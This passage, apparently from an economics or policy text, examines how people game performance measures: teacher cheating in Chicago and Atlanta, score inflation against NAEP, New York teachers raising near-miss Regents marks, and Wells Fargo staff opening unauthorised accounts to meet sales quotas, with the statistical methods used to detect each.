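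One sign is a jump in scores that does not last. Altering an answer sheet teaches pupils nothing, so an unusually large gain one year should be followed by an unusually small one, or a fall, the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its gain in each year and calculated

fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5, while a class at the 95th percentile this year whose pupils are at the 10th next year scores 1.71.

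The other sign of cheating is an unlikely pattern of answers, because the quickest way to cheat is to change the answers to the same run of questions on many sheets. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to estimate how likely the pupil was to give each answer. They looked for identical runs of answers that would rarely arise by chance, and for answers that matched across the class more than expected, either throughout the test or on a few questions. They also looked for pupils who got hard questions right but missed easy ones. In one class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive difficult questions near the end of the test. That class gained 1.7 grade levels in a year, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the year after. The few pupils whose answers did not match the rest made ordinary progress in both years.

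Honest classes will sometimes show extreme score fluctuations or extreme answer patterns by luck, so the estimate of cheating depends on how often both occur together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 classes, 50 show the first sign and 50 show the second. If the two were unrelated, about 2.5 classes would show both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If 14 classes show both, then 11 or 12 of them probably involved cheating, although the calculation cannot identify them.

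Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1–2% of classes on any one test. In a typical year, 4–5% of classes, or about 200, had cheating on at least one of the four tests (one in reading and three in maths). They regard this as a minimum. When they altered real answer data, the method caught fewer than 4% of cases if they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, and about 90% if they changed nine answers for every pupil. The method would also wrongly flag nearly 40% of classes in which an outstanding teacher honestly produced gains that large, though such gains are very rare.

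Cheating increased where low scores were more likely to bring penalties under the 1996 rules. Among classes one standard deviation below average, the share with cheating on a given test rose by about 0.4 percentage points because of the probation rule and a further 0.65 points because of the promotion rule. These increases are large compared with the average of 1.1% across all classes. There was no significant change in classes one standard deviation above average, where few pupils or schools were at risk. Before the rules, teachers who cheated tended to alter answers for stronger pupils. Afterwards they shifted towards weaker pupils, who now had to reach a minimum score.

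Cheating depended on opportunity as well as motive. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' tests were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

Cheating was much too rare to explain the rise in Chicago's average scores. Jacob and Levitt calculate that even if every teacher who started cheating because of the rules had raised the class's reading scores by two grade levels, the city's average would have risen by only about a hundredth of a grade level.

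In 2002 Arne Duncan, who then ran Chicago's schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest, which also tested their method of detecting cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original. Of these, 76 were suspected of cheating, including four reported by anonymous callers or letter-writers. The other 41 were for comparison. Some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and the rest were chosen at random. The table shows how average scores changed between the original test and the retest, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

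| Type of class | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 | Fall of more than 10 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 | Fall of more than 10 |
| Anonymous tip-off | −6.8 | No retest |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | Slight rise | −3.3 |
| Random draw (both subjects combined) | −2.3 | −2.3 |

In reading, the classes with the most suspicious answers lost about a year's progress on the retest, while classes with ordinary answers kept all of their large gains. This comparison is important because staff had told pupils that the retest would not affect them. If pupils had stopped trying as a result, scores would have fallen sharply in every type of class.

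The method was less accurate in maths, where the most suspicious classes still showed above-average gains for the year when retested. This is probably because looking for large gains also picks out some classes that really learned a lot. Chicago opened investigations into 29 classes. It had almost never punished anyone for cheating on the test before.

In Atlanta, cheating was far more widespread. Georgia officials noticed that many classes' answer sheets from the 2009 state tests had unusually many wrong answers erased and changed to right ones. Jacob and Levitt could not check for this in Chicago because they never saw the answer sheets. State investigators reported in 2011 that 178 teachers and principals at 44 Atlanta schools had taken part in the cheating. The investigators blamed unrealistic targets and a culture of fear in the district. In 2015 a jury convicted eleven former employees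 of racketeering.

### Comparing state tests with a national test

The Chicago retest is an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same thing with no rewards or penalties attached. Researchers such as Daniel Koretz have used audit measures to check the results of whole districts and states, where a gap between the two tests can reveal coaching as well as cheating. For states, the usual audit measure is the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Roughly every two years, about 1,750 pupils from 100 schools take it in each state, grade and subject. It doesn't report results for individual schools, so a school has almost nothing to gain by preparing for it.

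Suppose a state introduces penalties and the average score on its own test then rises by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the old scores to the 66th. Over the same period, the state's NAEP average rises by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move the pupil only to the 54th. The other 0.3, three-quarters of the gain on the state test, is score inflation if both tests measure the same learning equally well.

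Early comparisons often used pass rates. Education Week (2007) reported that the share of California fourth-graders who were proficient in reading was 15 percentage points higher on the state test than on NAEP in 2002, and 27 points higher in 2006. In Texas, the gap grew from 48 points to 53.

The gap between state and NAEP pass rates can widen even without score inflation, because it depends on how many pupils are near each pass mark. Suppose 50% of a state's pupils pass the state test and 16% meet NAEP's higher standard. If every pupil then improves by 0.2 standard deviations on both tests, the pass rates rise to 58% and 21%, and the gap grows from 34 points to 37. This effect could explain a change as small as Texas's, but is unlikely to explain one as large as California's. A state can also widen the gap by making its own test easier to pass.

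Comparing changes in average scores avoids the problem of pass marks. Brian Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. In two earlier estimates that reardon and colleagues cite, one of them Jacob's, state scores rose by about 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores over two years. One estimate covered four states in the 1990s and the other covered 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

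Their own comparison is much larger, with 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024. It covers only periods when the state kept its test and pass marks the same, and it leaves out the pandemic years. On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. Between 2022 and 2024, NAEP scores fell by an average of 0.006, while state scores rose by about 0.044. A gap of 0.05 every two years is small, but it would add up to 0.2 over eight years. Few trends last that long, because states keep changing their tests.

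Several things besides gaming could produce this gap. State tests follow the state's own curriculum more closely than NAEP does, so pupils may really have learned material that NAEP leaves out. In the example above, if 0.1 of the missing 0.3 came from such material, only 0.2 would be inflation. According to Education Week (2010), the states with the largest gains on their own tests often did not have the largest gains on NAEP, and a study by the Center on Education Policy gave closer alignment as one possible reason.

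Students may also try less hard on a test that has no consequences, such as NAEP. Constant low effort would lower NAEP scores in both years, so it wouldn't create a gap between the two trends. Effort would create a gap only if it changed on one of the tests, for instance if students began to try harder on the state test once it carried penalties.

So few pupils take NAEP that more than half of the variation between states' two-year score changes is sampling error. A gap in one state over two years is therefore weak evidence. An average over hundreds of comparisons is much less affected by sampling error, but it still cannot separate score inflation from differences in what the tests cover.

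*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, argues that researchers have only thin evidence that high stakes and coaching inflate scores. It says that they relied heavily on one study by Koretz and colleagues, which named neither the school district nor the tests, and that they dismissed deliberate cheating as an explanation for inflated scores. The objection has some force against the early research, because nobody could independently check the district's results, but less against the later comparisons, which use public data from most states. Those comparisons show only that scores diverged, not how much of the gap is due to coaching and how much to cheating.

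State scores remain informative despite the gap. After allowing for measurement error, reardon and colleagues put the correlation between two-year changes on the two tests at between 0.74 and 0.83, so states that improve more on their own test usually improve more on NAEP too. This makes it possible to correct a state's result, much as the formula in the first section corrected a pupil's lucky score. Their figures since 2015 imply that

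expected NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (state test change − 0.029)

The two constants outside the multiplication are the average changes on NAEP and on state tests. If a state's own test rose by 0.13, the predicted rise on NAEP is therefore about 0.01.

In Reardon and colleagues' model, estimates made by correcting inflated test scores have a typical error of 0.033 standard deviations, compared with 0.047 for the NAEP sample. The corrected scores can be more accurate because nearly every pupil takes the inflated test, which leaves little sampling error. But the correction relies on the gap between the two tests staying fairly stable. When the researchers predicted results for years left out of the model, the typical error was about 0.03 for 2022–24 but between 0.05 and 0.06 for 2017–19.

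### Evidence that pupils learned more

NAEP scores rose in most states after 2002, although more slowly than scores on the states' own tests. Schools had little reason to coach pupils for NAEP, so the rise probably reflects learning. Penalties may therefore have improved learning, despite Campbell's warning that test scores lose their value once they become the goal of teaching. But it is hard to tell whether No Child Left Behind caused the rise, because other things changed at the same time, including the national standards for teaching maths.

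Dee and Jacob estimated the effect of the No Child Left Behind Act by comparing states. About half had already introduced similar penalties in the 1990s, so the Act changed little there, while in the other states the penalties were new. Dee and Jacob extended each group's earlier trend in NAEP scores past 2002 and measured how far actual scores departed from it. For example, if scores were ten points above the trend in states with new penalties and three points above it in the others, they would attribute the seven-point difference to the Act.

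By 2007, the Act had raised fourth-grade maths scores by an estimated 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. Scores rose in all five areas of maths on the test, from 0.16 standard deviations in measurement to 0.26 in algebra, so the gains did not come from drilling a single topic. The gains were larger for pupils from poor families. In eighth-grade maths, the average effect was 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, but low-scoring pupils made clearer gains. Dee and Jacob found no reliable effect on reading, where scores before 2002 had moved too irregularly to show a clear trend. Riehl and Welch (2022) note that studies of school accountability often find larger effects in maths than in English.

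The estimate is valid only if nothing else affected the two groups of states differently after 2002. Dee and Jacob checked for changes in poverty, household income and the share of pupils whom schools excluded from NAEP, and found nothing that would explain the result. National trends cannot show what would have happened without the Act, although other researchers had concluded from them that it did little for learning.

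The penalties themselves seem to have raised scores. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, who studied the state systems of the 1990s, found that NAEP scores rose faster in states where poor results had consequences for schools. They found no clear effect in states that only published the results. The evidence was more mixed in Chicago, where reading and maths scores on the city's test rose faster after 1996 than in other large cities in the region, but younger pupils did not make similar gains on a low-stakes state test.

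None of this contradicts the evidence of score inflation, because pupils can learn more and still learn much less than the state test implies.

NAEP is still a test, and a school could raise scores on it while neglecting other things that help pupils later in life. Adult earnings are a broader check, and schools cannot coach pupils for them. Deming and colleagues followed five cohorts of Texas pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. The state rated each high school by the share of tenth-graders who passed tests in reading, writing and maths. A school's lowest pass rate in any subject, for any group of pupils, determined its overall rating. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low Performing", a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995, and this minimum rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000.

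Because the standard kept rising, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues compared cohorts that faced different levels of risk at the same school. When a school was in danger of being rated Low Performing, its pupils did better on the maths test and took more maths courses. They were later more likely to attend and finish a four-year college, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. Almost all of these benefits went to pupils who had low scores before high school.

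By contrast, in schools close to earning a higher rating, "Recognized", pressure did not raise test scores, and low-scoring pupils ended up with fewer maths credits, less education and lower earnings. The likely cause is that schools classified these pupils as needing special education, which meant their scores did not count towards the rating.

The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it cannot show whether Texas pupils as a whole were better off than they would have been without ratings. But it does show that the same kind of pressure can help weak pupils in one school and harm them in another. This may be partly because each exemption raises a low pass rate less than a high one. A school where 25 out of 100 pupils pass would have to exempt 17 of those who fail to raise its pass rate to 30%, so it may find teaching them more practical. A school where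 75 pass needs to exempt only seven to reach 80%.

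## New York exams marked by the pupils' own teachers

Unlike teachers in Chicago, who had to tamper with answer sheets to raise scores, New York teachers marked their own pupils' exams. For years they raised many marks that fell just short of a pass. A pass counted towards the pupil's diploma, and the evidence suggests that teachers acted mainly to help the pupil. In this kind of gaming, the assessor acts on behalf of the person assessed, who may never know about it.

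### What a pass was worth

New York State has held Regents exams, named after the board that oversees its schools, since 1878. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) covers the exams in New York City from 2004 to 2013. To graduate, pupils had to pass exams in five core subjects, which were English, maths, science, US history and global history. A mark of 65 out of 100 in all five earned a Regents diploma, and at first 55 was enough for a less prestigious "local" diploma. The state phased out that option, so most pupils who started high school from autumn 2008 needed at least 65 in each subject. An Advanced Regents diploma required further passes in maths, science and a foreign language. Pupils who failed an exam could resit it.

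Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers under detailed state guidance, but essays and open questions still left room for judgment. In maths and science, state rules required different teachers to mark the open questions again whenever the total came to between 60 and 64. Principals could order the same for totals between 50 and 54. The stated purpose was accuracy, but re-marking papers that had just failed could change a result only from fail to pass. The practice became known as "scrubbing". It spread to most subjects, according to *New York Ends Practice of Scrubbing Regents*, a 2011 news report in International Business Times.

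### Counting the raised marks

No record shows which marks teachers raised. Dee and colleagues estimated how many they raised from *bunching*, an excess of scores at or just above a threshold and a shortage just below it. They adapted the method from research on taxpayers whose reported incomes cluster where the tax rate changes. Researchers can use it wherever a reward starts at a threshold, such as when employees are rewarded for meeting a quota for using AI tools.

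Suppose the pass mark is 65 and teachers raise only papers that scored 63 or 64. An analyst counts the pupils at every mark, leaves out 63, 64 and 65, and draws a smooth curve through the rest. The curve predicts 50 pupils at each of the three marks. The actual counts are 20 at 63, 20 at 64 and 110 at 65.

missing below the pass mark = (50 − 20) + (50 − 20) = 60

extra at the pass mark = 110 − 50 = 60

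Teachers therefore moved up about 60 of the 100 pupils who would otherwise have just failed, or 60%. The number of pupils missing below the line should match the number of extra pupils at 65. If 60 were missing but there were only 20 extra, the analyst would have drawn the curve badly or set aside the wrong marks. The analyst cannot tell from these counts which 60 of the 110 pupils got help.

The curve depends on the assumption that, with honest marking, the number of pupils changes gradually from one mark to the next, including at 65. This assumption could fail for several reasons unrelated to cheating. New York converts raw points to the 0–100 scale, and on one biology exam in 2004 two raw totals both became 77, so 1,820 papers scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78. Dee and colleagues corrected for such quirks. Pupils who resit until they pass could also create an excess of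 scores at or just above 65, so the study counted only first attempts. Pupils would have struggled to aim for exactly 65 and then stop working, because only the markers saw the conversion chart.

Bunching measures only the extra generosity around the pass mark. A teacher who adds three points to every paper shifts the whole curve and leaves no bump at 65.

### How common it was

The main data cover 1.6 million exams taken by about 515,000 pupils between 2004 and 2010. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised 43.9% of the scores that would have fallen just below 55 or 65, or 5.7% of all exams. Andrews (2016), a Stanford report on the research, says that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

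In maths and science, where teachers could award single points, almost all the extra papers scored exactly 65, the pass mark. Teachers had to look again at near-misses in these subjects, so they might have been correcting honest mistakes, but honest corrections would also have moved some papers from 62 to 63, or past 65 to 67.

The English exam gives a clearer test of whether teachers were correcting errors or lifting pupils over the pass mark of 65. One more point on an essay usually added four points to the final mark, so it raised a 61 to 65 and a 64 to 68, but a 60 only to 64. If teachers had corrected errors without regard to the pass mark, they would also have raised some papers from 60 to 64, partly refilling the gap left by those moved up from 64. The gap at 64 was, if anything, slightly larger than at the marks below it. Teachers apparently left papers at 60 alone because they needed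 two changes to pass. The state's tests for younger pupils also had important pass marks, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no bump.

Teachers across the city's high schools raised near-misses, but the share varied, from 24% at the 10th percentile of schools to 56% at the 90th. A pupil's chance of a diploma could therefore depend on which school marked the paper.

Teachers raised marks on 6.6% of exams taken by Black and Hispanic pupils, against 3.6% for White and Asian pupils, because more Black and Hispanic pupils scored close to a pass mark. Among pupils who just missed a pass, teachers raised the marks of 43% of Black and Hispanic pupils and 47% of White and Asian pupils. They were also less likely to add points for pupils with a disciplinary record or more than 20 absences. Part of the racial gap among pupils who just missed came from differences between schools,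 and part from how teachers in the same school treated different pupils, perhaps because of traits such as attendance.

### What stopped it

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an exposé based on the researchers' early analysis. That May, the Board of Regents banned the re-marking of near-misses. In 2012 some New York City schools piloted central marking, in which teachers from other schools marked the papers. All the city's schools had switched to it by June 2013. The table shows the estimated share of near-misses at 65 that teachers raised in each June's exams.

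| June exams | Marking rules | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-marking allowed | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Pilot schools marked centrally, others as in 2011 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | All marked centrally | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The 2010 figures are higher than the average for earlier years partly because 65 had become the cutoff that mattered for nearly every pupil. The ban on re-marking removed about four-fifths of the problem. Central marking removed the rest, and the 2012 comparison is good evidence of this because schools outside the pilot barely changed that year. No school used central marking without the ban, so nobody knows whether it would have been enough by itself.

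### Why teachers did it

Dee and colleagues checked in several ways whether teachers raised more marks where the school had more to lose, and found no evidence that they did. That pattern would be expected if teachers had been protecting their schools.

- Teachers raised about 60% of near-misses in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems for penalising schools, and 42% after both were in place.
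- Schools that had missed their federal targets the year before raised 44.1% of near-misses, and schools that had met them raised 43.8%.
- Schools to which the city had given a D or F raised 43.4%, against 42.1% for those with an A or B.
- In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. They raised 41% of near-misses, and the schools without the bonus raised 44%.

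The experiment is the most convincing of these, because the schools that could earn the money were selected at random. The comparison over time is weaker, since the diploma rules changed during the same years.

Teachers raised 37% of near-misses in optional exams such as physics and chemistry, which pupils took to earn a better diploma. So they were not simply trying to get pupils over the minimum for graduation either.

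The habit seems to have been specific to certain groups of teachers. In schools where all of a subject's teachers stayed, a rate ten points higher in 2004–06 was associated with a rate about nine points higher in 2007–09, compared with less than one point higher where they had all left. The two history exams, which the same teachers probably marked, had similar rates within a school, while most other pairs of subjects had only weakly related rates.

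Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They infer this mostly by ruling out other motives, and they admit that they cannot settle the question. Because their tests compare schools under more and less pressure, they could not detect a selfish motive that teachers everywhere shared, such as not wanting to teach the same course to the same pupil again. In Chicago, unlike in New York, cheating rose with the penalties. This may be because teachers need a strong reason to alter an answer sheet but very little to mark an essay generously when the rules already require them to rescore it.

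### What a raised mark did for the pupil

Dee and colleagues used the reform to estimate the effect of a raised mark. Comparing pupils who got 65 with pupils who got 64 would not show this effect, because teachers chose whom to help. The study instead took everyone who scored from 60 to 65 (or up to 68 in global history) and compared the change in their results after 2011 with the change among higher scorers. A teacher who turned a 63 into a 65 kept the pupil within this range, so the range held much the same kind of pupil before and after the reform, although the number who passed changed.

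For every 1,000 pupils in the range, about 272 fewer passed at the first attempt after the reform, and about 46 fewer graduated. If the reform affected graduation only by causing those extra fails, the effect of a raised mark is

46 / 272 ≈ 17 percentage points

The published estimate is 16.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 21. The effect was still 15.6 points six years after the pupils started high school, so those who lost out were not just slower to finish.

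However, a raised mark reduced a pupil's chance of taking the courses for an Advanced Regents diploma by an estimated 9.8 percentage points. The effect came mainly from maths. A pupil whose introductory algebra mark was raised to a pass did not have to study the subject again, and may have lacked the grounding for the next course. This estimate is much less certain than the one for graduation, with a confidence interval from about zero to 20 points.

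Dee and colleagues combine the two effects. Out of 100 pupils whose marks teachers would have raised under the old rules, about 50 resat the exam, passed and got an ordinary diploma anyway. Another 23 never passed, but would have failed to graduate for some other reason. About 17 lost a diploma that a raised mark would have given them. The remaining 10 resat, passed and went on to the advanced courses, so failing at first seems to have helped them. A teacher marking exams with scores of 63 and 64 would have had trouble telling pupils in the last two groups apart.

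Across the city, raised marks added about 1,000 graduates a year. Without the raised marks, the graduation rate among the pupils studied would have been 75.6% instead of 76.6%.

### Lenient marking in Sweden

Swedish teachers also mark national tests at their own schools, using central criteria. The economists Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found that scores there also bunched just above the grade boundaries. To estimate the effect of a raised score, they compared pupils within the range of scores that teachers adjusted with pupils just outside it. According to Dee and colleagues' summary, a raised score led to between half a year and a year of extra education. The gain was larger for low-skilled pupils, who also showed some sign of higher earnings.

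The Swedish study compares pupils with different scores, so it has to estimate from one group how the other would have done. The New York study compares the same range of scores before and after a reform, which is safer, but its data stop before college and work. Both found that a few undeserved points can keep a weaker pupil in education for longer. Similarly, a study in Romania found that after the authorities put cameras in exam rooms, both cheating and poor pupils' access to college fell. But raised marks do not always help. Another study found that pupils from American middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school later.

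### What it cost everyone else

None of these estimates includes the effect on people whose marks nobody raised. Suppose employers can see only who has a diploma, and pay everyone in each group the average value of that group's work. There are 99 graduates whose work is worth $20 an hour and ten pupils without a diploma. One of the ten just missed a pass and does work worth $18 an hour, and the other nine do work worth $14.

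| | Pay with strict marking | Pay if the near-miss passes |
|---|---|---|
| The 99 graduates | $20.00 | $19.98 |
| The near-miss | $14.40 | $19.98 |
| The other nine | $14.40 | $14.00 |

The pupil gains $5.58 an hour. The 99 graduates lose two cents each, too little to notice, and the nine left behind lose 40 cents each. These losses also total $5.58. If a diploma works only as a signal, the teacher's kindness transfers money to this pupil from other people, mostly from those who did worst.

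Real diplomas probably do more than that. Pupils whose marks teachers raised stayed in high school longer, and if they learned something there, their gain did not all come at other people's expense. That gain has to be weighed against the loss to pupils who missed out on advanced maths. Dee and colleagues could not measure how employers or colleges responded, so the net effect is unknown. The harm to others can be easier to see where university places are limited, because a pupil with an inflated grade may take a place from a better pupil whose school marked strictly.

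The raised marks probably made the diploma only slightly less informative on average. Only about one graduate in 77 got the diploma because of a raised mark, and a pupil who scores 63 knows nearly as much as one who scores 65. Raising every paper that scored 60 to 64 up to a pass would have had the same effect as lowering the pass mark to 60. But teachers raised only some of these papers, so a pass meant less at a generous school than at a strict one. A state that wants to help pupils who just miss can openly lower the pass mark, which treats them all alike.

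New York has instead decided that pupils will not have to pass the exams to graduate, starting in the 2027–28 school year, though they will still sit them in four subjects to meet federal rules (Heyward, 2026, *NY students will still have to take Regents exams*). The board expects to hold its final vote on the regulations in June (Post-Journal, 2026, *New Role For Regents*). For now, the pass mark is generally still 65. The New York State Education Department's *Directions for Scoring Regents Examinations* (2026) forbid re-marking a paper, whatever its final score. Teachers also may not mark their current pupils' papers in the subject they teach them, but colleagues at the same school may.

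The change removes the main reason to raise a pupil's 63 to a pass, but pupils will still need course credits, which their own teachers award. The advocacy group EdTrust-New York has warned that standards could diverge between districts. Dee and colleagues think teachers probably also inflate course grades to save pupils from failing. That would be harder to detect, because course grades have no common mark scheme and no state-wide distribution to compare them with.

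## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, had quotas for the number of products they sold. To protect their jobs, they falsified customers' records, and thousands of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for and often did not know about.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the results of an investigation led by four of the bank's independent directors, for which a law firm interviewed 100 people. In 2020 the bank also admitted to a detailed statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it met certain conditions for three years.

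### How the bank set its quotas

Wells Fargo's strategy was *cross-selling*, which means selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000 until 2016 it published a cross-sell ratio, the average number of products per customer household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. The ratio was a proxy for how well the bank met its customers' needs, since a household that keeps its savings, cards and bill payments at one bank probably finds that bank useful.

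Carrie Tolstedt headed the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. She and Matthew Raphaelson, the division's head of planning, were responsible for the sales goals, which rose almost every year until 2013. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Regional managers passed the goals down to their branches. Reports called Motivators ranked managers by sales, and a scorecard showed each employee's progress every day. Some senior managers in Los Angeles and Arizona phoned their subordinates several times a day for the latest figures.

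Bankers also earned bonuses, but these were small. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Four more sales a day is about 250 more in a quarter, so the extra $550 works out at just over $2 a sale. When investigators asked dismissed staff why they had cheated, the staff often mentioned pressure and seldom the bonuses. They may have thought pressure a more respectable excuse than money, but the bonuses probably did matter less to them than the risk of a bad review, humiliation in front of colleagues or dismissal for missing the goals.

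Gaming also raised the next year's quota, because the leaders set goals as increases over past sales and rarely subtracted unwanted accounts. Suppose a branch's customers need 1,000 new products a year, and its staff sell those plus 100 useless ones. If the goal rises by 10% a year, the branch has to sell 1,210 products the next year, 210 of them useless, and 1,331 the year after, 331 of them useless. Over those two years, a 21% increase in total sales more than triples the number of useless products.

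### How staff met the quotas

Some of the gaming was plainly criminal. Staff forged signatures to open accounts, ordered debit cards in customers' names and made up PINs to activate them. They also gamed the quotas with customers' cooperation, by persuading people to open second accounts they didn't need and by signing up their own relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

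The bank checked the quality of sales, but staff gamed the checks too. At one time, a new account counted as a sale only if it received a deposit of $100. Some staff moved the money from the customer's existing account without asking, a practice known as *simulated funding*. The bank also surveyed customers about the service they had received. To keep the bank from reaching customers who might complain, some staff entered false phone numbers or their own email addresses. In one branch, this led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' phone numbers. Chicago's retest could expose cheating because specially trained staff gave it, whereas much of the data for Wells Fargo's checks came from the staff they were meant to catch.

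The funding rate remained an informative check. This was the share of new checking and savings accounts into which someone put more than a trivial sum, and it fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2008 onwards it was also below the monthly average each January, when the bank set higher daily targets for a sales campaign called Jump into January. By 2016 the rate had risen above 95%. Bankers' bonuses had by then come to depend on it, so the rise could have come from more simulated funding. But suspected cases fell steadily from late 2013 until the data end in July 2015, so most of the improvement was probably real.

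### Counting the false accounts

In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published Wells Fargo's own findings in a *Consent Order* (2016). The bank estimated that between May 2011 and July 2015 its staff had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised, a total of 2.1 million accounts.

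A year later, Wells Fargo (2017) raised the estimate to 3.5 million suspect accounts, about 2% of the more than 165 million reviewed. Improved methods added about 450,000 accounts from the original period, and extending the review back to January 2009 and forward to September 2016 added another 981,000. The longer review also found 528,000 suspect enrolments in online bill payment.

The true number could be higher or lower. The reviewers looked for suspicious patterns of use, and some accounts that customers had agreed to will have shown the same patterns. For example, a customer who tried the bill-payment service once with a tiny sum and then gave up would leave the same record as an employee faking a sale. But the review did not cover debit cards or anything before 2009, although the gaming began by 2002, and it was not designed to find accounts that customers had agreed to but did not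 need.

Wells Fargo refunded about $6 million in fees on 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts, or about $32 per account. Some customers' credit ratings also suffered, which can make later borrowing more expensive. The bank agreed to a separate class-action settlement of $142 million.

The suspect accounts barely changed the published cross-sell ratio. When consultants recalculated it without all unfunded accounts, accounts with suspected simulated funding and suspect credit cards, it fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter. One reason is that the bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days, which removed them from the ratio.

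Unused products affected the ratio much more. Debit cards and bill-payment services could count towards it for up to four years after their last use. In 2015 the division's leaders recognised that up to 10% of the products in the ratio had gone unused for a year. At the ratio's 2013 level, that would be about 0.6 products per household, fifteen times the largest effect of the suspect accounts.

The growth of the cross-sell ratio was especially misleading. The ratio rose by 0.11 during 2013, and the bank told investors that cross-selling had reached a record. But 0.04 of the rise came from counting international money transfers as an additional product, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year. Although the ratio still showed roughly how many products households held, its growth that year was not evidence that customers were using more of them.

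### Blame, penalties and restrictions

Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales, nearly all of them at branch level. It treated them as isolated wrongdoers. Wells Fargo's directors rejected this explanation and identified the root cause as "the distortion of the Community Bank's sales culture and performance management system". They also blamed aggressive managers and a decentralised structure that let Tolstedt resist scrutiny from the rest of the bank.

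The figures broadly support the view that the sales goals caused the misconduct. Allegations of sales misconduct per employee nearly tripled between 2007 and late 2013, as the goals became harder to meet, and then declined. But from 2013 the bank both eased the goals and policed staff more closely, so it is unclear which change reduced the allegations. Newspaper coverage may also have prompted some of the reports at the peak. Regional managers and the Department of Justice provide better evidence. The managers had complained for years that the goals were producing junk accounts, and the Department also concluded that the goals were the cause.

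Any board that investigates its own company has a reason to overlook its own role. The Wells Fargo directors admitted some failings, such as not pressing hard enough for Tolstedt's removal. In the Fortune commentary *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) objected that they had still largely ignored the board's central role.

The bank abolished product sales goals in its branches in September 2016, and in January 2017 it introduced a bonus scheme based on customer service. Its first penalties totaled $185 million. The CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2016), a summary of the case, lists $100 million for the CFPB, $35 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and $50 million for Los Angeles. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases.

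The board cancelled or took back more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. The OCC also brought cases against eleven former executives and, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025), collected more than $43 million in fines. The last three cases, all settled in 2025, brought in very little. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, two former auditors paid $150,000 between them, down from the $8.5 million they were originally ordered to pay. Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's former risk officer, had faced a $10 million penalty and paid nothing.

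The cap on the bank's size may have mattered more. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of its order on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The OCC had ended its own order on sales practices in 2024. According to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, one public enforcement action against the bank remains open, out of more than a dozen it once faced.

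### Paying for one measured part of a job

Economists had described this kind of failure long before the scandal. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A bank employee might spend an hour selling three accounts or finding out that a customer needs none. If the bank pays for each account sold, the employee earns less by finding out what the customer needs. The more the bank pays per account, the more the employee neglects unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when part of the job is easy to measure, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

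In George Baker's theory, set out in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), a measure is a good basis for pay if the actions that raise it most are also the ones that help the employer most. A measure can fail this test even if it closely tracked the employer's goal before anyone was paid for it.

A small example shows how a bonus can do harm. Bank staff can put in genuine effort *g*, which finds customers products they need, or fake effort *f*, which creates useless accounts. As in the Kenyan model of phone use, each kind of effort costs half its square. A unit of genuine effort is worth 1 to the bank, and a unit of fake effort does 0.6 of harm. But faking is a quick way to produce accounts, so the bank's count of sales is

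count = g + 2f

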